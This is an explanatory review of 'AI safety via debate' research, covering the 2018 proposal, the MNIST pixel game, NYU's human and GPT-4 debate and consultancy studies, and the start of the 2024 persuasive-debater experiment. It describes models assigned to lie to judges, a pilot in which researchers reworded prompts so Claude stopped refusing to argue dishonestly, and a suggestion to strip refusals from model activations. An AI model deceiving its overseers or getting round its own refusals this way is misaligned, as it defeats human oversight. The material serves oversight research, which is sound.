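# AI debate research outside its founding team: what spread through papers and what moved with people

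## The debate proposal and the two routes by which it spread

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge sides with. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for a person, who knows less or can do less than the debaters. They hoped that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still tell which argument was sound.

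Several groups took up the debate proposal from the published paper. Its authors also took the idea to new jobs, and Irving in particular went on to lead new teams that worked on it. How much these moves added to the paper's own influence is hard to judge without knowing what the proposal was and how much of it the authors left undone.

### Scalable oversight

Most ways of training a model to behave well need someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. If a person can do the task herself, the model can copy her. If she can't, she may still be able to judge the result. For example, nobody can steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots, trains models on such comparisons. Neither method works well when she can't do the task and the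 flaws in the result are too subtle for her to find.

Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has changed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. A 2016 paper on concrete problems in AI safety, which Amodei and Christiano co-wrote, defined it as the problem of training a model well when human attention is limited. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. A supervisor who is short of time needs help deciding where to look. Debate is mainly for a supervisor who may miss an error however long she looks, because the system is more skilled than she is.

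*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the present-day example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Somebody has to decide whether the result is sound, but repeating the project by hand would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

No one has yet shown that any method solves this. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale. He also said that every leading lab's plan includes some version of scalable oversight, whereas Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both statements are probably compatible, because Irving seems to have counted any arrangement in which models help to supervise models, while Bodkin and colleagues seem to have meant more formal protocols.

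### How the game works

In its simplest version the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may give the same one).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater simply tries to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can answer without holding a debate. Both debaters can be copies of a single model that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. Human judges are slow and costly, so the team also planned to train a second model to predict the judges' verdicts and let it judge most of the games.

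"AI safety via debate" uses the running example of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, because a judge may feel sure of Bali at one point and of Alaska a moment later.

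The debaters follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing every consideration that bears on Bali and Alaska. A debater who abandons a line loses. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won. This rule is harsher than ordinary discussion, but it keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and replies, and a single path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a weak Go player who watches two professionals play one game can conclude that the winner is probably stronger, without understanding the moves.

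The debate proposal depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper does not present this as a theorem about people. The claim may be true for only some questions and judges, and only experiments can show which.

They hoped that, if the central claim holds, both debaters would tend towards honesty at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that ordinary training would get close to that equilibrium without making the models much weaker than ones trained with no safety measures. Any of these hopes could fail even if the central claim were true. They sketched one possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to catch a liar because they never meet one, so one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. They also worried about the judge, because people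 show belief bias, a habit of rating an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that works.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program $H$ that must finish in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. What $H$ can work out by itself is the class P. If a single debater may hand $H$ a proposed solution $x$ to check, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. Now let Bob reply to Alice. She wins if she has a statement that survives every possible reply, which in symbols is

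$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

where $q$ is the question. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" and another "for all". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof takes two lines, because a textbook theorem already states that every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form.

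Irving and colleagues used the example of counting primes, and a version with sixteen numbers shows where debate gets its power. There are six primes between 1 and 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. The judge asks her to split the count, and she says there are four in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Two true counts can't add up to a false total, so at least one is false, and Bob points to 9–16. Alice then claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob picks 13–16. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob picks 15–16. Now she has to name the prime, and she says 15. The judge checks only that number, finds that it is three times five, and rules against her.

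The judge checked three small sums and tested one number, without counting the primes himself. Doubling the list adds one round, so a list of $2^{100}$ numbers, too long for any computer to go through, would take a hundred rounds. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to attack.

It is unclear how far the theorem applies to human judges, since it lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, and people can't be tailored that way. Irving and colleagues called the result only an analogy, and conceded that it assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that a winning strategy may exist without any training process finding it. They also construct problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect,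 but on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if $k$ of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes added by $k$ bad labels is closer to $k$. These constructed worst cases show that a few wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes, though they don't show that typical debates are this fragile.

### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in sentences, so the original experiment tested debate on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to guess a digit from only four or six of its inked pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each pixel for both debaters by playing out ten thousand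 continuations against the judge.

In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge compared only the two named digits. For each image, the program tried all nine possible lies and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. In a looser version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit, averaged over who moved first.

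| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The numbers people usually cite are in the right-hand column, but a good part of that gain comes from requiring the liar to commit to one claim. Without that requirement, about half of the improvement remains at six pixels and less than a third at four. When the honest side also had to move first at four pixels, it won 51.0% of the time, barely better than the result with random pixels. This fits the theory, in which short debates work because each side has to declare its claim and stand by it. It also means that honesty had a modest advantage in this experiment, which the rules made much larger.

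Most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9. "AI Safety via Debate" attributes this to the ban on revealing blank pixels, which kept an honest debater from pointing to the empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. More important, the liar could select misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas a debater who uses sentences can also make up evidence.

The team also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They may say whatever they like, but each can reveal only one true pixel. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass, and Alice points out that grass would show green above or below the spot as well. Bob has to keep adding lies to support the earlier ones, until the dispute comes down to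 a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the work, reports that the honest player tended to win when staff played, and that they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. Nobody formally scored these games, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

### What the authors left to others

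Irving and colleagues were frank that they had a proposal and one basic experiment, and much of their paper is in effect a list of work for somebody to do. On the human side they wanted:

- a proper trial of the single-pixel game, or of a version in which the judge can't see a Wikipedia page and each side has a budget of one revealed word;
- debates between people in which the experts have more time, information or training than the judge;
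- tests on moral questions where judges are biased, to see whether going from one step of argument to two or three reduces the bias.

For machine learning, "AI Safety via Debate" called for more games that, like the digit game, imitate some feature of human judgement without needing language, followed by natural-language debates with real human judges as soon as models were capable enough. It also called for better theory that accounts for fallible judges and limited debaters.

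Take-up was slow at first. Four and a half years later, Bowman and colleagues wrote that debate and its rivals were promising but that nobody had shown empirically that any of them worked. Work on the list continued in 2026 with *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which accounts for what judges believed before each debate to distinguish what they learned in it from what they already knew.

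*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), from New York University, introduced consultancy, a baseline that recurs in these later experiments. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. If judges do better with two opposed experts than with one unreliable expert, the opposition itself is probably helping.

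Information asymmetry makes the debaters stronger than the judge by letting only them read the source text. Their advantage is greater knowledge rather than better reasoning. The digit game used the same kind of advantage because no model available in 2018 could reason better than its judge.

### Papers and people

An idea like this can spread through publications or through the people who hold it. The paper, the announcement and the website were open to everybody, so any group could run one of the missing experiments without asking permission. All three authors also left OpenAI. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on theory, according to Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Irving led a team at DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI safety institute, as he mentions in *Why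 I joined AISI*. He has since co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution.

One can reasonably argue that the people matter more than the papers. In its launch post, Resolution claimed that science moves fastest when very good researchers share a building and talk all the time, and that organisations which swap ideas every six months will manage few exchanges if superintelligence is only a few years off. The founders also hold that much of research depends on a tacit sense of which theorem or experiment is worth pursuing, which people develop through long practice and close mentoring. They were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this, so they weren't neutral.

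Irving told 80,000 Hours that while at OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems. She found a flaw in the rules, fixed it and ran the debates again, in quick cycles, until she and her colleagues hit a flaw they couldn't fix. A reader of the 2018 paper would have had to set up that process from scratch, though nothing in the paper prevented that.

The effect of the moves depends on what would have happened if Irving had stayed put, or had left the field and only the papers remained. The best available comparison is with groups that none of the proposal's authors had joined or built. If those groups ran much the same experiments about as soon and about as well, the moves probably added little. The moves look more important if those groups left untouched whole parts of the list that Irving's teams took up.

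This comparison treats the outside groups as a control. A good control would differ from Irving's teams only in having had no contact with the authors beyond reading their papers. It would have similar money, models and staff, and the same goals. Shared goals matter because a group that studies persuasion for its own sake may ignore the theory of debate for reasons unrelated to who moved where.

The actual groups meet these conditions only in part, and the departures bias the comparison in different directions. A university lab with less money and weaker models will get less done, which makes the moves look more valuable than they were. Contact with the authors makes the moves look less valuable, because some of what the outsiders achieved may have come from those conversations. Contact began early. The 2018 paper thanks people for comments on first versions of debate and for discussions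 at a retreat that January, before publication. Samuel Bowman, the senior author of the New York University study, had also co-written the 2022 paper on scalable oversight with Dario Amodei.

Two further distortions are harder to correct. An outside group starting in 2023 could read the papers from Irving's later teams as well as the original, so "only the papers" already includes some results of people moving. Groups that read the proposal in 2018 and did nothing left no record, which makes papers look more effective at spreading the research than they were.

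## Experiments with human debaters at New York University

Researchers at New York University (NYU) ran the kind of experiment called for in the 2018 proposal, with debates between people in which the debaters knew more than the judge. Their 2022 experiments found no benefit from debate, and a more elaborate one in 2023 found a modest benefit. How much the later result proves depends largely on what debate is compared with.

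### Sentences in place of pixels

An earlier NYU experiment resembled the digit game, with sentences in place of pixels. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) assigned a model one answer to a multiple-choice question, right or wrong. The model picked the sentence in a passage most likely to convince a second model of that answer. The questions came from English exams for Chinese students, and teachers had written the wrong options to be plausible.

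The team then showed people the question, the options and one chosen sentence. On the larger exam set, which had four options per question, people picked the most persuasive model's answer 42.0% of the time. Sentences chosen by people did about as well (41.6%), and chance is 25%.

People who saw no quote picked right answers 52.5% of the time and wrong ones 15.8%. People who saw a well-chosen quote picked the model's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% when it was wrong. The quotes roughly doubled a wrong answer's chances of being picked, and the gap between right and wrong answers grew only from about 37 points to about 44.

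Perez and colleagues also found a problem relevant to training debaters against a model judge. One persuader tried every sentence on the judge model and chose the one that swayed it most. Another only learned to predict the same judge's reactions, but it persuaded people more often (42.0% against 38.4%). The researchers suspected that trying every sentence sometimes selected one that exploited a quirk of the judge model and meant nothing to a person.

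### The null results of 2022

NYU's later experiments with stories used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues built there. Most of its passages are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and each question has four options. The NYU slides *Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) give the reading time as tens of minutes. To check that skimming wasn't enough, the builders gave some readers 45 seconds with a story and others as long as they liked. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong. The unhurried readers also marked the wrong option they found most tempting, which later experiments could use as the false answer for debaters to defend.

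For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters. A writer earned ten cents each time a judge accepted a right answer and fifty cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question with the whole story available. In some rounds they saw only the story, and in others they also saw short quotes that the writers had picked for each side, with or without the arguments.

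The table shows how often judges were right, split by which of QuALITY's original readers had found the wrong option tempting.

| What the judge saw | Tempting to both kinds of reader | To hurried readers only | To unhurried readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotes | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotes and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

Quotes raised accuracy by four to ten points, and adding the arguments lowered it by two to five. Judges took a median of 57 seconds when they also had arguments to read, against 54 with quotes alone, so many probably skimmed. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

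Two writers, each trying to win, chose the quotes. Their opposing selections helped these judges, but the prose around the quotes did not. Quotes chosen by a neutral person might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

One obvious possible explanation for the null result was that the writers hadn't seen or rebutted each other's arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and allowed five minutes per judgment. (Michael and colleagues later wrote that both 2022 studies gave judges 90 seconds, but only the single-turn study did.) Judges could abstain, and the team varied how strongly the pay encouraged them to.

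Reading arguments and rebuttals made no significant difference to judges' accuracy. With mild encouragement to abstain, judges were right 74.8% of the time with quotes alone and 72.2% after also reading arguments and rebuttals. With strong encouragement, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%, and the share of wrong answers was nearly the same (13.7% and 13.3%). A small benefit could easily go undetected with sixteen judges, but the results showed no sign of one.

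Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, and each type averaged above seven. At least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to what they were rebutting. But the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one better than the other, so there may be no lie for a debater to expose.

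### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues changed the design so that the judge never saw the story. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains the general method, called sandwiching. Nobody can score a supervisor on questions that no human can answer, so experimenters use questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, then test whether a method of oversight helps non-experts get closer to the experts' level. When the story is hidden from the judge, anyone who has read it can serve as the expert.

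Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Michael and colleagues used only hard QuALITY questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, and left out those that a reader could answer from one or two sentences of the story.

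The judge began each debate by assigning probabilities to the two answers. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes, which the software checked against the story and highlighted in yellow. Debaters could lie in their own words but couldn't fake a highlighted quote. Between rounds, the judge updated the probabilities, asked questions, and either ended the debate or took a penalty for another round.

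The payment was a deduction from the judge's score,

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is certain and right at the first opportunity scores 0, and one who stops there on fifty-fifty scores −1. A judge who puts only 1% on the right answer loses more than six points. Under this rule judges do best on average by reporting what they actually believe. The team ranked them on a leaderboard, and paid them by the hour whatever they scored.

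In the matching consultancies, the single expert could write twice as much per turn. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent the worst case of RLHF, where a model learns to sound right to people who can't check its answers.

The experiments also departed from the 2018 rules by assigning debaters their answers and by not requiring judges to punish every lie they caught. An honest debater who misreads a story can look like a liar. Judges mostly turned against exposed liars anyway. At least one debater with the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

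### One question under both methods

"The Cool War" is a story about a Russian spy called Pashkov, who sells small arms to two Cubans. One question is why he sells them. The right answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The judge began at 50%. In the opening statements, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured disturbances near the United States, and the judge's probability on the right answer fell to 30%. Stopping there would have scored $\log_2(0.3)$, or −1.74. The judge continued, and the honest debater explained how the sale fitted Pashkov's other plans, which brought the probability to 60%. In the next round the honest debater quoted the moment when Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The other side had no reply to this. The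 judge went to 99% and stopped, having continued twice, for a score of

$$\log_2(0.99) - 0.05 \times 2 \approx -0.11.$$

A different judge got the same question as a consultancy, with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer. This judge was suspicious and worked hard. At one point the judge asked what evidence a person defending the other answer would use. The consultant admitted that the Cubans were arrested, and called it a tough case to make. The consultant had earlier copied out the passage in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never mentioned that he plants it. After eleven turns the judge put 40% on the right answer and gave up, which scores

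$$\log_2(0.4) - 0.05 \times 10 \approx -1.82.$$

A judge who made no effort would have scored −1. Michael and colleagues chose this pair of transcripts for the contrast, so it isn't typical, but it does show the mechanism that debate relies on. The second judge had no way of knowing which passage to ask for, but the first judge didn't need to know, because a debater who had read the story had an interest in bringing it up.

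### The results

The team collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. In some of them GPT-4 argued in place of people, but the judges were always human.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge right | Rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
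| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Judges were right more often in human debates than in human consultancies, and they needed about two-thirds as much text. On average, they saw 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The highest accuracy they could have reached was probably around 92.5% rather than 100%, because the debaters thought that some of the official answers were arguable or wrong.

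Only human debate had an average score above −1, the score a judge could get by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start. Judges in consultancies were right three times out of four but still averaged below −1, because they lost points for using many rounds and were too confident when wrong. Debate reduced this overconfidence but did not remove it. Judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate were right 88% of the time.

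When GPT-4 argued, debate was no better than consultancy. About a third of the text that GPT-4 debaters quoted was text they had already quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters. In the debate about Pashkov, both GPT-4 debaters kept returning to the same sentence about disturbances near the United States, each claiming that it supported their side. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was an honest one, perhaps because its clumsy lies helped them more than its vague arguments for the truth. Michael told Quanta Magazine that a later team got results from AI debaters by making the models good enough at debating.

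Accuracy in debate rose from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with skilled people, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues suggest that if this trend continued as AI systems became more persuasive, debate would become more useful just as other supervision became less so. This is the paper's most interesting claim but also one of its weakest, because neither change is statistically significant. Chat models are also trained in ways that discourage lying, so GPT-4 and people differ in more than skill.

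### Why judges went wrong

The team read every human session that the judge got wrong and tagged the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a lying consultant | n/a | 52% |
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
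| Liar played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side didn't answer the other debater | 21% | 0% |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% | 4% |

On this evidence, many of the mistakes in debates look fixable, some by requiring judges to wait a round before stopping and others by using more skilled honest debaters. The main problem in consultancy is harder to fix and would probably get worse with a cleverer consultant.

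There are two reasons to be cautious about these percentages. They imply 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies, so 46% is only eleven debates. The people doing the tagging also knew which side was right. As Michael and colleagues acknowledge, it is much easier to go back to the story and find the quote an honest debater should have used than to imagine the lie a better liar would have told. Better debaters would strengthen both sides, but the tags show only how much the honest side could improve.

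Obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can point to the faulty step, had made OpenAI's debates about physics fail, but the NYU researchers didn't find them to be a serious problem. This is arguably to be expected when a quote can settle most disputes. The researchers also didn't test biased judges, another request on the 2018 list. The judges had no strong opinions about the obscure science-fiction stories being debated, so in 91% of the debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

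### What changed after 2022

Michael and colleagues credit the better result to several changes.

- **Open-ended length.** A debater always had to reckon with another round, so a lie could come back to hurt them. In 2022 the argument ended after one rebuttal at most.
- **A judge who could ask questions.** Judges could tell the debaters what was bothering them and demand a particular quote.
- **A larger gap in knowledge.** The 2022 judges could skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. In 2023 they had nothing else to go on.

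These explanations are all plausible, but the team made the changes together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The debaters also changed, from freelance writers to people who mostly had competitive debating experience and who met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong.

It's also not clear that the 2023 study reversed the 2022 finding. The 2022 studies compared arguments with no arguments, and found that quotes alone did as well. The 2023 study compared two opposed experts with one unreliable expert. It had no group of judges who saw only the quotes from both sides, so it could still be true that the quotes helped and the prose around them didn't. The judges' questions make this less likely, since they led debaters to produce quotes they might not have chosen.

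### How firm is the ten-point gap?

The difference between 84% and 74% has a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty-five. Based on the error counts, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 21 points. If judges had chosen the wrong answer in one more debate, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06.

The groups weren't perfectly matched either. Debates began in February 2023, but the team didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June or add GPT-4 until July, and some participants joined or left in between. By June the judges had months of practice at debates and little at consultancies. That probably favoured debate, although general experience of judging may have helped the later consultancies. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between judges, and the difference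 between debate and consultancy remained just below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0487).

Another complication is that some of the judges were authors who had designed the study. Two of them made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged. Leaving those two out would lower accuracy in debates to about 80%. A fair comparison would also leave them out of the consultancies, but the published figures don't allow that.

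These weaknesses drew criticism as soon as the user habryka shared the study on the AI Alignment Forum in the link post *Debate helps supervise human experts* (2023). One commenter concluded from the wide error bars that the study had in effect found nothing. Only one pair of the four settings differed significantly, and only just, and the commenter suspected that academics would have called any result promising.

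The suspicion about motives doesn't hold up because, as another reader pointed out, some of the same people had just published two papers with "does not help" or "doesn't help" in the title. The statistical complaint has more merit. One of the authors replied that they hadn't corrected for testing several pairs because they had always treated human debate against human consultancy as the main comparison and expected a clear difference there. He also said that each debate took about two person-hours, which kept the sample small, and that a story that takes half an hour to read creates only a small gap in knowledge for debate to close.

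This is a reasonable defence, and the efficiency results support it, since debates were shorter than consultancies by a margin that chance can't easily explain. Dan Valentine, who worked on a later debate experiment, also reported that his team had GPT-4 judge the NYU transcripts and that it too was more accurate on the debates. That suggests the advantage is in the transcripts and not just in how nineteen people happened to judge them. But because the transcripts are the same, any luck in them would affect GPT-4's results too, and GPT-4 was probably trained on the stories, which are in the public domain. Debate probably did help these judges, by an amount that could be anywhere from trivial to large.

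### Should the consultant have to lie?

Even a precise ten-point gap would leave open whether consultancy is the right baseline. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger objects to making the consultant defend a random answer. He proposes letting the AI choose its answer and training it to make the answer and its justification as convincing as possible. If true answers are usually easier to defend, a consultant trained this way will mostly choose them, even though it isn't rewarded for honesty itself.

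The NYU figures suggest how much this could matter. Judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants overall, and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right roughly 88% of the time with honest ones. If consultants could have chosen their side, and had always chosen the truth because it is easier to argue for, judges would have been right about 88% of the time, slightly more often than the 84% they achieved with debate.

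This calculation favours Roger. Judges are easier to convince of the lie on some questions, and a consultant who could recognise those questions would choose to lie on them. Still, the calculation suggests that much of debate's advantage in the NYU study came from forcing half of the consultants to lie. NYU's baseline makes sense as a worst case, and it measures how much protection an opponent gives against a liar. But a lab choosing between methods would want to know whether debate beats the best alternative, and the baseline is a poor guide to that.

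Akbir Khan, another debate researcher, disagreed with Roger. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of three is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who heard only one of them would accept it. So he thought judges in a consultancy have no good way of telling truth from lies, whoever picks the answer. In a debate, the judge hears both arguments and has to compare them.

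Khan's example works if the two arguments are equally convincing on their own, because then the consultant has no reason to prefer the true one. If the true one is even slightly more convincing, Roger's training pushes towards it. So they mostly disagree about how often a judge finds the true argument more convincing on its own, and how often it wins only because someone attacks the false one. Roger accepted that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, where the replies matter more, but thought experiments would have to show when this starts.

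Later studies tested more versions of debate and consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a random answer. It also tested open versions, in which the AI chose which answer to defend. One of its authors conceded that open debate was somewhat less accurate than open consultancy, though they hadn't tried letting both debaters choose freely. At NYU, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) added "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a consultant for each side but the two don't answer each other.

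### Code debates judged by non-programmers

Hiding a story creates a gap in knowledge, but the people who proposed debate were more worried about systems that understand things their supervisors can't. In 2024 members of the NYU group tried to create a gap in understanding with computer code. The judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the function would produce. A programmer could work it out, but the five judges had no programming experience. They had already judged debates for another research team.

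They ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, and language models did all the arguing. Judges could search the web but visited fewer than one site per session on average. One reader of the results found the low number odd, since a judge could have asked both models what to look up.

In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo debated fairly simple functions and couldn't argue competently for the wrong output. The team then moved to much harder problems and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying, so they removed every such hint. They also gave the dishonest model something concrete to argue from, a step-by-step record of the code running that another copy of Claude had altered to fit the wrong output. The dishonest model still made obvious mistakes. The honest model also made too many mistakes on these problems, so a judge who caught an error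 learned little about which side was lying.

The team dropped the project in that form. They didn't regard the result as evidence against debate, because judges did well in the consultancies too. Good scores there normally mean that supervision is going well, but here they meant that the dishonest consultants were too weak to test debate, since a second expert can protect judges only from arguments that would otherwise fool them. GPT-4's failure as a dishonest consultant in 2023 was an earlier example of this problem.

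The researchers thought an industry lab might be able to run the experiment, because labs may keep versions of their models without the training that makes them refuse, and can afford large-scale reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download, might also have worked, but they expected it to take a lot of effort. A commenter suggested an easier method: removing the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals. That would have stopped refusals like Claude's, but probably wouldn't have helped with a model that is willing to lie but bad at it. The NYU group knew which experiment it wanted to run, so its failure probably had more to do with access to models than with distance from the people who proposed debate.

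## The experiment on debating with more persuasive language models

Michael and colleagues suggested that debate would become more useful as AI debaters improved, but they had compared only two levels of debater, GPT-4 and people. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put together twenty language-model debaters of varying skill to look for a trend. Judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but when a single expert advised the judge, a more persuasive expert made the judge less accurate.

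Khan led the project at University College London, and four of his nine co-authors gave Anthropic as an affiliation.

### Four protocols

The debates used hard questions about QuALITY's science-fiction stories. As in the NYU work, everyone who read the story without a time limit had answered these questions correctly. Each debate was between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the judge couldn't see the story.

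In debate, two copies of a model each defended one of the two answers for three rounds, writing at the same time. In consultancy, which followed the NYU version, one model defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, and replied to questions between rounds. The team made two versions of each method for human judges.

| Protocol | Who argues | Who asks questions between rounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
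| Static debate | Two models | Nobody | A person |
| Interactive debate | Two models | The same person | A person |
| Static consultancy | One model | GPT-4-Turbo | A person |
| Interactive consultancy | One model | The same person | A person |

The static versions gave every judge a finished transcript, so a questioner's skill or effort couldn't affect the comparison. In other tests, a language model served as the judge.

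The debaters' instructions changed with each round. In the first, they had to give the judge enough of the plot to follow the argument. In the second, they attacked the opponent's case, and in the third, they defended their own case against the opponent's attacks. They planned each argument in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge. The instructions for interactive debates included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

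### Checked quotes and word limits

As at NYU, a simple program checked the debaters' quotes by searching the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked quotes with a match as verified and the rest as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. The program didn't check whether a quote was fair, so a debater could still mislead the judge with a real sentence taken out of context.

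Human judges understood the colours, but model judges needed more careful instructions. To test the model judge, the researchers altered finished transcripts so that one side's verified quotes became unverified. At first the judge gave these quotes as much weight as before, so the researchers rewrote its instructions until it gave them less.

The researchers also had to control length, because GPT-4-Turbo as a judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters got up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so that the judge read at most 900 words under either method. Model judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers had the model judge each debate twice, with the answers swapped.

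### Making debaters of different strengths

The tournament used four underlying models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The team created debaters of different skill levels from the same model mainly through best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged.

1. The model writes N versions of its next argument, and the program checks their quotes.
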